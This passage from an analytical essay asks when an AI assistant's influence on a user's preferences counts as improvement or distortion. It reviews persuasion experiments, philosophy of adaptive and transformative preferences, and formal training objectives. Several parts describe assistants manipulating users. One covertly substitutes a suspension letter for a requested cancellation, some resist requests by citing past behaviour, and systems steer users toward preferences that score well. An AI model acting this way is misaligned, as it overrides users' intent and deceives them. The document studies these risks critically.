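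How hard the AI argues also matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with models that informed people in their usual way. The models told to argue had a large effect on people's positions. The usual models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

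This could account for the donation result, if the advisers there helped people think instead of asking them to give. The human advisers were told that another participant would ask them for advice, which is very different from being told to raise money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was better at changing people's attitudes and, when given the task of raising money, at getting them to give real money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. So AI can sometimes change what people do, as well as what they say.

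By the same reasoning, the 86% in the Anthropic trial probably overstates the effect an ordinary agent would have, since the researchers had told theirs to advocate. But even an ordinary agent has to choose how to write the code, which makes delegated work different from conversation. A voter can ignore an argument, but an analyst has to choose a measure of productivity by the end of the hour, and the agent has already proposed one and offered to compute it. To use a different one, she has to think of it, defend it and perhaps ask for the work to be redone. Some of those who followed the agent may have accepted a default more than they changed their minds.

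The trial lasted about an hour, so it showed that the agent changed a great many decisions, but not that the analysts would choose the same measure a month later on a different project without the agent. The effects of persuasion tend to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's political opinions remained after a month. But when an analyst submits a report, or someone makes a donation or sends a message to a sister, the influence only has to last until they act.

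## When is a changed preference an improvement rather than a distortion?

Teachers, friends and books change people's standards too, and people are often glad of it. A good music teacher may leave her pupils bored by songs they used to love. If this doesn't harm them, it isn't obvious why the same effect is worrying when an assistant causes it.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes Bill, a man who has never cared for classical music but decides to open himself up to it. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and subscribes to the symphony. Suppose he also asks an assistant to choose the nightly piece, and rates each choice. His numbers match those of Ruth, the novelist, but the two features are immediate appeal and depth instead of candour and reassurance. Over ninety days the pieces lose appeal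 and gain depth, the weights he gives these features swap, and his rating rises from 5.4 to 7.2.

Bill and Ruth would each have given only 4.8 to what they received on day 90 if they had rated it by their original weights. If neither would have changed without the assistant, the induced shifts are also the same size. So a company couldn't tell from these figures, even if it could get them all, which user had learned to hear more in music and which had learned to like flattery.

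### Being glad afterwards

One way to tell an improvement from a distortion is to ask people whether they are glad their preferences changed. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Under their test, a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

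The test works well for people who already know what they want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and forgets his medication until his doctor starts sending him text messages. Luke already wanted to take his medication when the messages started, and he is glad afterwards that he got them.

Mary is a harder case. A default puts her on a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had put her on an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Since she would be content either way, her contentment can't show which default was better. Sunstein accepts this. In such cases, the test rules out only the outcomes that people end up disliking. To choose among the rest, a planner has to ask directly what is good for people, or look at what well-informed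 people pick when they must choose for themselves. Sunstein also concedes that the test offers limited reassurance when the planner has altered people's preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

Ruth may be in Mary's position. If her assistant had become blunter instead of gentler, she might have come to value bluntness and given it a 7.2 too.

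Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that the gladness will last. Sunstein's example is Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor dwells on what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines Thomas looking at a medical website shortly before surgery, finding the risks described just as vividly, and wishing he had refused. On this view, Thomas's preference depends on the context he is in, and the doctor chose that context rather than replacing one preference with another. Because Thomas's judgement varies with the context, we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in.

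Sugden's objection suggests a way to check whether Ruth's taste for reassurance depends on the setting. She could stop using the assistant for a few weeks, read a frank report from an editor, and then say what kind of feedback she wants on her next chapter. If she asks for criticism again, the taste did depend on the setting. If she still wants reassurance, the change is lasting, but the assistant may have produced both the taste and her approval of it.

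### Wanting less because less is on offer

We have a particular reason to distrust someone's contentment when they have lost an option. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a book first published in 1983, calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox doesn't want the grapes because he believes he can't have them, yet if satisfied wants are all that matters, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, this change in preference happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

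Over Ruth's ninety days, the candour of the replies fell from 6 to 3. If she stopped wanting criticism because she had stopped getting it, her 7.2 doesn't show that she lost nothing. But Bill could still play any easy tune he liked, so his taste can't have changed because easy tunes had become scarce.

It is less clear what is wrong with the fox's preference. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn) attributes the fault to covert influence, meaning influence whose workings the person can't be aware of. Such influence undermines autonomy because the person hasn't decided on the preference for herself. The fox therefore differs from someone who knows that the grapes are out of reach and deliberately trains herself to stop wanting them, which philosophers call character planning.

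Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that the argument does not show anything wrong with preferences formed this way. An everyday example gives the reply some support. A woman who grew up in a house full of music may love it for reasons she has never noticed, and few people would call her love defective.

If the cause of a changed preference was hidden from the person, that may be a better reason to re-examine the preference than to dismiss it. The fox would probably give up his low opinion of the grapes if he learned where it came from, whereas the woman would probably still love music after learning how she came to love it. The company could show Ruth that the replies have become half as candid and that her taste has changed with them, then ask what she wants now.

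### Agreeing beforehand

Asking people whether they approve of a change before it happens avoids the risk that the influence has produced their approval. Ruth would presumably say no if asked on day 0 whether she would like to become someone who prefers comfort to criticism.

What people say in advance may not show how much they care, though. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control issue. Sugden objects that Sunstein first told them that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts. He cites a news report that customers of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. The two figures measure different things, but a user who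 locks her assistant into frank criticism until her novel is finished gives better evidence of what she wants than one who ticks a box in a survey.

Advance agreement works less well for Bill, who doesn't yet know what he would be agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) illustrates this problem in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* by imagining that Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who accepted all recommend it, but the bite may have changed what they care about, and you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you could learn in no other way and changes your core preferences. Having a child or emigrating can be transformative. Someone who tries to choose by imagining her future life doesn't know what it will be like or what she will value once she is living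 it.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an example from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe. It seems reasonable to look, even without knowing what is inside. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for her, which is how many people want to make such choices. Nothing in the example suggests that looking into the box changes people's values, as becoming a vampire does, so their reports are easier to trust. Reviews from contented long-term users of an assistant may be closer to the vampires' advice, because using the assistant may have changed their values.

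Learning to enjoy string quartets is much less drastic than having a child, but Bill faces a mild version of the same problem. He could never begin if his earlier self had to approve the change with full knowledge of it. Jonathan, another of Sunstein's characters, liked talking on his phone while driving until some vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. His earlier self would have refused the change outright. Giving the earlier self a veto would protect Ruth, but Jonathan would still be talking on his phone while driving.

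There may also be no good moment to ask. The Stanford entry points out that love changes people in small steps. Neither coffee with someone nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but after decades together each person may have changed in ways neither could have imagined. Ruth's weekly exchanges could add up similarly.

Waiting until afterwards doesn't fully solve this, because she may no longer remember what it was like to want criticism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this kind of lost access to earlier experience as an open research question. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, agree that people's own judgement gives no single answer about transformative choices, since they might be happy either way. They think asking what is good for people might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

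### Working towards a taste

Callard offers a way to defend Bill's change even though he couldn't fully assess it beforehand. She distinguishes two ways of changing oneself. In self-cultivation, a person changes to serve something she already values, as Callard did when she gave up vegetarianism to be a good guest on visits to her family in Hungary. In aspiration, a person works towards a value that she doesn't yet fully hold. Bill will sound hollow if he says he is listening for the sake of the music, because he can't yet hear what is good about it. But he has some sense that there is something to hear, and he knows that his appreciation falls short. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that this gives him a reason to keep listening, and that no reason drawn only from his existing values could replace it.

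Callard's view of education bears on satisfaction ratings. She thinks students go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting. That makes them different from ideal consumers, who know what they want before they enter the shop, even though students can also choose courses, pay for them and post reviews. Nor does she think teachers should decide what adult students come to value. The teacher she admired most would listen to her and then reply, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, and then find that she had more to say. An assistant could help Bill in a similar way by asking what he noticed in last night's piece before suggesting the next one.

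In Callard's account, a change is a person's own work if she made it because she saw a reason to be in the new condition. Bill passes this test. Ruth drifted into her new taste, although by day 90 she could probably explain why encouragement suits her. Such explanations call for some caution, because the analysts who worked with Anthropic's coding agent gave good arguments for choices that a coin flip had largely determined. Having the reason before her taste changed would be better evidence that the change was Ruth's own work.

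The account is limited because Callard assumes that the changes under discussion are for the better. A person could work just as hard to acquire a taste for cruelty. The two examples could also be reversed. Ruth might decide that she is too hard on herself and ask the assistant to help her enjoy encouragement, while Bill's assistant might add difficult pieces to a playlist without telling him. Only Ruth's change would then be her own work, but Bill would still have come to appreciate the music.

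### Preferences about preferences

Ruth may enjoy flattery but wish she didn't. Her wish is a meta-preference, a preference about what her preferences should be or how they should be formed. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and would rather not have them. Judging a change by Ruth's meta-preferences lets her set the standard, and she doesn't need to know in advance how the change would feel. This approach also supports Bill's wish to become someone who loves music.

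However, Franklin and colleagues warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also challenge the popular method of identifying a person's real interests by asking what she would want if she were calm and fully informed and had plenty of time to think. Some people feel that their true preferences show in emotional moments, so choosing the calm self as the judge already relies on a meta-preference that not everyone shares.

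Influence can also change meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that how people resolve conflicts between their preferences often depends on their circumstances, the people around them and how someone presents the issue. An assistant could persuade Ruth that her old wish for criticism was unhealthy perfectionism. She would then enjoy the flattery and approve of enjoying it. Asking whether she approves of her approval wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant could have influenced that judgment too.

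The test is therefore better at detecting a distortion than at ruling one out. If Ruth enjoys the gentle replies but wishes she still wanted the tough ones, the company has good reason to investigate. If she doesn't wish that, the change could still be a distortion, because the assistant may have changed her view of criticism along with her taste.

### Judging the process

Since every judgement Ruth makes could be a product of the influence, another approach is to examine the influence itself. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and that a good result doesn't always excuse the method. The literature suggests four requirements:

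- **Truthful.** If Ruth's assistant told her that harsh criticism makes beginners give up, the claim should be true. A careful selection of true statements can mislead too, so checking each sentence isn't enough.
- **Open.** Ruth should be able to find out that the assistant leans towards encouragement and that this may affect what she wants.
- **Resistible.** Franklin and colleagues cite Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. They also cite Thaler's objection to "sludge", which includes needless obstacles to doing what is in one's interest. A setting for frank criticism buried four menus deep would be an example.
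- **Reversible.** Paul observes that people can simply try a new experience if it is minor or easy to undo. But undoing the choice may not undo its effects. Ruth can cancel her subscription in a minute and keep her taste for comfort for years.

These requirements would catch much of what is troubling about Ruth's case, but none is a perfect guide. Bill may never again enjoy the simple songs he used to love, but that doesn't make his change bad. Sunstein also describes Ted, a smoker who quits because he can't bear the graphic pictures on the packets. The pictures seem to work more through disgust than reflection, yet Ted wanted to quit beforehand and is glad afterwards that he did.

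A change can also meet all four requirements without being an improvement. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth on the first day that it tends to be encouraging, shows her how to switch to frank criticism, and reminds her every month. She leaves the setting alone, and her tastes change as before. Her novel may be worse for it, but she had a fair chance to choose otherwise, and the company seems to have no right to overrule her. Franklin and colleagues' term "permissible preference change" fits this case well, because the company can have treated Ruth properly even if she is no better off.

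### A standard for the assistant

The tests so far all try to decide which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. When people change because they learn something, the assistant can aim at what they would want if better informed. But people also change through drift, deliberate choice, or adapting to their surroundings, and then their later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the norms that suit its role, as we might expect of a good human assistant.

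On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants, or that her wishes in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her deeper values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may try to dissuade a user who is angry and wants to hurt someone.

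This departs less from current practice than it may seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that paid annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. Their judgements already teach the model something about a role.

The advantage for Ruth is that the target no longer changes whenever her tastes do. If the norms for commenting on a manuscript include pointing out serious faults, the assistant should mention the problems in chapter four on day 90 as well as on day 0, though it can adapt its tone to her. Her ratings still help it learn what she likes, but a high rating doesn't by itself prove that it did its job. The company also doesn't have to decide first which Ruth is the real one, as it would with a formal objective based on her past or future self.

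The proposal still requires a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, including some kinds of drift, but they acknowledge that it isn't obvious where to draw the line. Any answer would depend on considerations like those above, such as whether Ruth was misled and whether she could have had criticism if she wanted it. Norms also differ between roles, and Ruth may use the same assistant as an editor and as a friend within an hour. An editor should mention a weak chapter, but a friend comforting her after a rejection might leave it for another day.

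Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that everyone with a stake in an assistant should negotiate the norms for its role, which would make it harder for one company to shape them to its own interests. But the people negotiating will often be users themselves. In the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, participants became more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot. If years of use change what the public expects of a good assistant, the role's norms could shift in the same direction as the preferences they were meant to replace.

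## Should the earlier, the later or the uninfluenced self be the judge?

*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a 2020 forum post, uses two examples to show how hard it is to choose which self should judge. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries will refuse them, but might come to love them after a few tries. Someone who has never taken heroin will normally refuse it too, but will normally ask for more after taking it. If the earlier self always decides, people never learn to like strawberries, but if the later self always decides, an assistant may give people heroin. The post also rejects preventing all changes of preference, because people could then learn nothing about their own tastes.

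Whoever writes a training objective still has to choose which self is the judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and find a weakness in every one. In their formulas, θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t and H is the number of steps. Here, R_θ(t) is short for the score that the self in state θ gives to what happens at step t, and Σ is short for the sum over all steps. The goal of training is then to find the policy with the highest expected total.

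### The present self and the final self

The real-time objective lets the self of each moment judge that moment:

Σ R_θₜ(t)

The rationale for this objective is that each moment should be judged by the person living through it. Bob's case is a counterexample, because from the third step the objective rewards turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A human player cares about the team's score but also about which job she does, and doing a job makes her enjoy it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions can enjoy three trips per soup, while one who likes carrying plates can enjoy only one. If she starts out preferring plates, a robot partner trained on her real-time score has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and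 carries onions, which she will come to like.

Asking the final self to judge everything in hindsight gives

Σ R_θ_H(t)

Letting the final self judge resembles rating a conversation after it is over. This has the benefit of hindsight but ignores every earlier self, so an assistant can do anything to a person as long as she approves in the end. In Bob's case, the assistant needs only one step to do this.

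### The initial self

The obvious alternative is to let the user's starting preferences score everything that follows:

Σ R_θ₀(t)

If later changes in a user's preferences can't affect the score, the system seems to have no incentive to cause them. The objective leaves Bob alone, and it would have kept Alice's assistant from comforting her into giving up her diet. It also resembles a common way of building AI systems, in which developers first learn a model of what people want and then train a system to satisfy it.

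Bob does well only because he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first meets the system, the best-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovered by chance, the system would push him back, because the Bob who first met it would have wanted that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where the system unnaturally holds a person to a particular set of preferences. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a client who starts out attached to unhealthy patterns of thought, encouraging those patterns even when he was about to question them.

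This can happen even when the starting point is harmless. The *Overcooked* player who prefers plates might be about to drop an onion into a pot on her way back across the kitchen, which would take almost no effort and help the team. But in the model, one onion moves her preference halfway from plates to onions. She might then want to spend more time on onions, which she wouldn't have valued originally, so a robot serving her initial preferences has a reason to block her path.

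Periodically updating the record of what a user wants may not help. Once a system has kept her from changing, she may confirm at each update that she likes things as they are.

An assistant's memory can cause a related problem even if the assistant wasn't trained on the user's initial preferences. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that used earlier exchanges as a reason to resist a new request. When one user asked for a final image prompt, the assistant refused, listed the images the user had already tried that day, pointed out that several of these had also been "final", and attributed the request to procrastination.

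Yang then tested the consequences in an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed their instructions. When it wrote a suspension letter instead of a cancellation letter without saying so, about as many people sent a letter as usual, and 75.0% sent the assistant's version. Eleven of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The others may have been persuaded that suspension was better, so the assistant didn't necessarily overrule everyone who sent its version. The public reports can't show how common the problem is either, because Yang searched for complaints of this kind.

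Yang doesn't count it as lock-in when an assistant keeps to a lasting rule that the user has authorised. Alice authorised such a rule when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has more reason to follow her explicit commitment than its own guess about the sort of person she used to be. But she would still need a way to cancel the rule if, for example, her doctor lifted the diet.

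Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what could happen if everyone had an assistant anchored to their past values. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values, and her values move a fraction α of the way towards the picture. Suppose her values move from 0 to 1 on some scale after a change in her life, while the picture is still at 0. If α is 0.2, the assistant pulls her back to 0.8. If λ is 0.1, the picture moves only to 0.1, so the assistant will keep pulling her back for some time.

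In the simulations, stronger anchoring left people less well adapted to a changing world, and faster updating made up for part of the loss. This follows partly from the assumptions, because people in the model count as better off when their values fit current conditions, and the researchers chose the strength of the anchoring instead of measuring it. The model also produces what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. People in the model use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, so a user and her assistant can stay in close agreement while the values they agree on fit current conditions less and less. The company would see only that she was still a loyal customer.

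### Derek the poet

An assistant that serves a user's initial self can lock her in as she was, but it can also change her. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

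In the example, Derek the poet scores each step of his new life at −10. Suppose that the ambitious Derek scores a step of poetry at 10 and a step of ordinary life at 0. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Who judges | Leave Derek alone | Keep him writing |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial Derek** | 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| **Derek at each moment** | 0 | 10 − (9 × 10) = −80 |

The initial objective therefore rewards making Derek a poet and keeping him one, although this turns him into someone who disagrees with the judge. That change adds nothing to the score, which comes entirely from the poetry. The total would still be 100 if the poet were a hundred times more miserable, because his opinion isn't counted.

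One could defend the objective here, since Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and some people think good poems are worth an unhappy life. Carroll and colleagues accept that readers may reject their verdicts on the examples. But even someone who admires artistic ambition might think the Derek who is now writing should have some say in whether he continues.

In another of their examples, a man called Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. He therefore drinks one, and scores his situation at −1. An assistant could frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He would then drink two, which the original Charlie would score at a perfect 0. The new Charlie would score it at −5, because he is still missing his target and is now anxious as well.

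Letting Derek's final self judge his life would be no kinder to him. The best policy by that standard is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. His old ambition would return, and he would approve of all the years he had hated while living them.

### The self who would have developed anyway

People change without any help from AI, so a fairer judge might be the person the user would have become by each date if the assistant had never acted:

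Σ, over the steps and over every possible θ, of P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R_θ(t)

Here π₀ is the policy of never acting. For each step, the formula averages the scores given by all the selves the user might have become by then under π₀, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the therapy chatbot's client had a 70% chance of coming to doubt his unhealthy habits by next spring without the chatbot's influence. From then on, the doubting self has 70% of the weight, so the chatbot has much less reason to encourage the habits. This avoids the kind of lock-in that keeps people from making changes they would have made on their own.

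The difficulty with using the uninfluenced self as the judge is that some of the best changes wouldn't have happened without the assistant. Without her AI trainer, Diana would still be tired and scrolling on her phone, and in that state she rejects the nudge. If Bill would never have come to love classical music without his assistant, the judge is a Bill who still wants immediate appeal. He rates the deeper pieces 4.8 and the easier ones 5.4, so the assistant does best by sticking to easy tunes. Tutors and therapists are there to help people change in ways they otherwise wouldn't, and they get no credit for that under this objective.

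It doesn't prevent all harmful influence either. Left alone, Derek would go on longing to be a poet, so his natural self gives the same instructions as his initial self. *Constructive Alignment* points out a related problem with comparing people to how they would have been without intervention. If their preferences already involve addiction, violence or discrimination, leaving those preferences undisturbed lets the harm continue.

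### Forbidding influence, or ignoring the future

A stricter approach goes back to the self of each moment but forbids the assistant to affect who that self is:

maximise Σ R_θₜ(t), using only policies for which P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π₀)

The condition requires the user's cognitive states to follow the same course, with the same probabilities, as they would have without the assistant. This makes the real-time objective look reasonable, because the system can't score better by changing the judge, but it leaves the assistant very little to do. With Bob, Diana and Derek, the only permitted policy is inaction. And since a cognitive state includes beliefs, a strict reading would stop Ruth's assistant from telling her that a character in chapter four has the wrong name, unless she was going to notice anyway.

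The myopic objective takes one step at a time and maximises only the current score:

R_θₜ(t)

A system that ignores the future can't plan to make users judge it more generously. It can still change them by accident, as clickbait does when it leaves people disillusioned. It also acts on whatever preferences a person already has, so it leaves natural Bob as he is but keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. It starts Derek on his career because the ambitious Derek approves of the first step and the system doesn't take later effects into account.

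### One privileged self

Designers could instead decide that one particular self, θ*, has the right preferences and let it judge everything:

Σ R_θ*(t)

The uninfluenced self might be the user when she is calm and well informed, or an ideal version of her that could never exist. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

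The objective works if the designers choose well which self to trust, but there is no formula for making that choice. The payoffs for Bob and Diana are identical, so someone who trusts natural Bob and energised Diana must be relying on what they know about conspiracy theories and exercise. And if the designers decide that Derek's ambitious self is his truest, the system will still make him into someone who hates the result.

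The choice is easier when there is something outside the person to check against. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, gives the example of factual accuracy. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to give higher ratings to replies that feel right given their existing beliefs. The paper recommends judging accuracy by calibration tests and forecasting scores instead of raters' approval. That would help if Ruth's assistant had misled her about whether criticism makes beginners give up, but the company can't use any test to determine how much criticism she ought to want.

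### Agreement among all selves

The last objective avoids choosing one self by asking all of them. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that the self in state θ expects from policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ.

Every self the person could become must think the assistant at least as good as no assistant. Among the policies that meet this condition, the designers pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other such policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this combination ParetoUD.

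The rule works well for the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The selves don't need to share a scale, because each one compares the assistant with inaction by its own preferences. The rule also guarantees that no self would rather the assistant had never existed, which none of the other seven objectives can guarantee in general.

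The drawback is that any self can veto any policy. Tired Diana scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100, so the trainer must stay silent. Every self that some policy could produce also has a veto, including selves that nobody would want to create. Bob might never become a conspiracy theorist, for example, but that possible self could still block a policy that teaches Bob to check his sources.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes the test and would often be the only option that does, which makes alignment trivial. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if nothing else passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This is sensible advice for a system that shows people conspiracy theories, but few people would scrap an exercise app because its users sometimes resent being told to exercise.

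The rule can also allow too much. In the water example, it permits frightening Charlie into aiming for three units. The anxious Charlie prefers drinking two units to one, because he is anxious either way and two is closer to his target. The original Charlie also likes the extra water, and he can't object to becoming anxious because the model has each self score only what happens, not the change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that future models let people score such changes directly, which would take their meta-preferences into account.

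The table gives the best policy for each objective, assuming that Bob and Diana start in their natural states and that the system acts over many steps:

| Who judges | Bob (conspiracy theories) | Diana (exercise) | Derek (poetry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self of each moment** | Push | Push | Leave alone |
| **Final self** | Push | Push | Push until the last step |
| **Initial self** | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
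| **Naturally developed self** | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| **Self of each moment, influence forbidden** | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| **One step at a time** | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| **One privileged self** | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| **All selves** | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

To both protect Bob and help Diana, someone must pick one self as the judge, and must make that choice separately for each of them.

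### Sharing the decision

If no single self is a reliable judge, several could judge together. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposed in 2019 that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values.

Ruth's figures show how this would work. On day 0, she rates the old replies 5.4 and the new ones 4.8. On day 90, she rates them 4.6 and 7.2. With equal weights, the old replies average 5.0 and the new ones 6.0, so the assistant has improved by this measure. The day 0 ratings would need more than 81% of the weight for the old replies to score higher. This calculation assumes that a point means the same to Ruth on both days. The method also doesn't settle who sets the weights, and any weight given to a later self gives a system some incentive to influence what that self will be like.

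*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements vary over time, and argues that whether to follow the earlier or later ones depends on why the judgements changed. If someone's views are still forming, it may be best to keep asking and follow the later, more settled answers. But if they considered all the information the first time and skimmed it the second, the earlier answers may deserve more trust.

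*Constructive Alignment* gives several selves a role but makes none of them the target. Its proposed system pursues an estimate of the person's well-being within a set of limits. One limit uses the final self, who must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back. Another uses a baseline. At each step, designers compare the preferences they expect with the assistant and those they expect under the baseline, and call the distance between them Δ(t). They then require

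Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time. The baseline can vary with the setting. For an educational assistant, it might be a human tutor, so the assistant could change a student about as much as a good teacher would.

Using two limits is more practical than requiring unanimity, and each can catch changes the other misses. On day 90 Ruth is happy with how things went, so she passes the first, but the second could still catch the change in her. Her weight on reassurance is then 0.7, while her counterfactual self's is 0.5, a gap of 0.2.

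Because the formula adds up the gap at every step, a lasting change keeps using up the budget after it has stopped growing. If Ruth's tastes never changed again, a weekly count would still add 0.2 × 52 = 10.4 over the next year. Bill's love of music would eventually exceed any fixed budget too, unless the baseline were a music teacher who would have changed him as much. The distance also ignores direction, so a shift toward flattery uses as much of the budget as an equal shift toward string quartets. The paper leaves the size of the budget and the choice of baseline to later work.

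### A baseline for measuring instead of training

A company can also use a baseline without training on it. It could record what Ruth wants on day 0, estimate how she would have judged the replies of day 90, and have someone compare that estimate with her actual judgments on day 90. Because the baseline is used only as a diagnostic, no system earns a higher score by pleasing the Ruth of day 0.

Using the score only as a measurement removes the objections that depend on a system pursuing it. Lock-in arises because a system is rewarded for keeping someone as she was, and a measurement alone doesn't reward it. Bill can go on learning to love difficult music while the company notes that his earlier self would have disliked it. Measuring what the ambitious Derek wanted doesn't push anyone into writing poetry. Permanent inaction is no longer a threat either, because a disagreement between selves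 is now a reason to look more closely rather than a veto.

The company also no longer has to pick one judge. Ruth's earlier, counterfactual and present selves rate the change in the replies at −0.6, +1.0 and +2.6. A training objective has to reduce these ratings to one number, but a report can include all three. Each rating compares the old and new replies by one self's standard, so nobody has to assume that a point means the same to all three selves.

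Other objections still apply. If the baseline is a Bob who already believes in conspiracy theories, his recovery will look like a decline in the service. If it is the ambitious Derek, his life as a poet will look like a success, and only his present ratings will show that he is miserable. The company therefore needs both figures, and it needs to allow for the possibility that the earlier self was wrong or didn't know what she was missing. It also has to decide what "without the assistant" means, which is no easier for a measurement than for a training objective. People also answer the same question differently on different days, so a small gap may just be noise.

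Measuring drift can also easily turn into training against it. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of its assistant and releases the one whose users have moved least from their starting preferences. This selects for the same thing that training on the baseline would, and the winner may be the version that is best at keeping people as they were. Paying a team a bonus for low drift would have a similar effect. The company can avoid this by investigating what changed Ruth's mind when the gap is large, and by deciding whether to change the assistant based on what it finds, not on the size of the gap.

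## How can one estimate what a user would have wanted without the assistant?

If a company asks Ruth on day 0 how much criticism she wants and asks her again on day 90, the difference between her answers includes any natural shift as well as noise, because people often answer the same question differently even when little has happened to them. To find out how much the assistant changed her preference, the company has to estimate how she would have answered on day 90 without it.

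### Answers that change on their own

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often people depart from their own earlier answers. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

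These rates can create a lot of apparent drift. Someone who gives her usual answer 90% of the time will give two different answers on two occasions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If 1,000 such users were surveyed before and after using an assistant, about 180 would seem to have changed their minds, even if nobody's preferences had changed. About 90 would switch in each direction, so the average would stay about the same.

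Some of the instability in the study may have been real change. The researchers fitted a model of each person's choices in each session, and the models differed slightly more the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and their choices alone can't show which.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period and a question closer to Ruth's. In 2023, 1,500 people described in their own words how an AI should behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them reread their statements, and 92.0% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Meanwhile, the share of the 530 who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Of the 20 themes identified in the statements, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more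 common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

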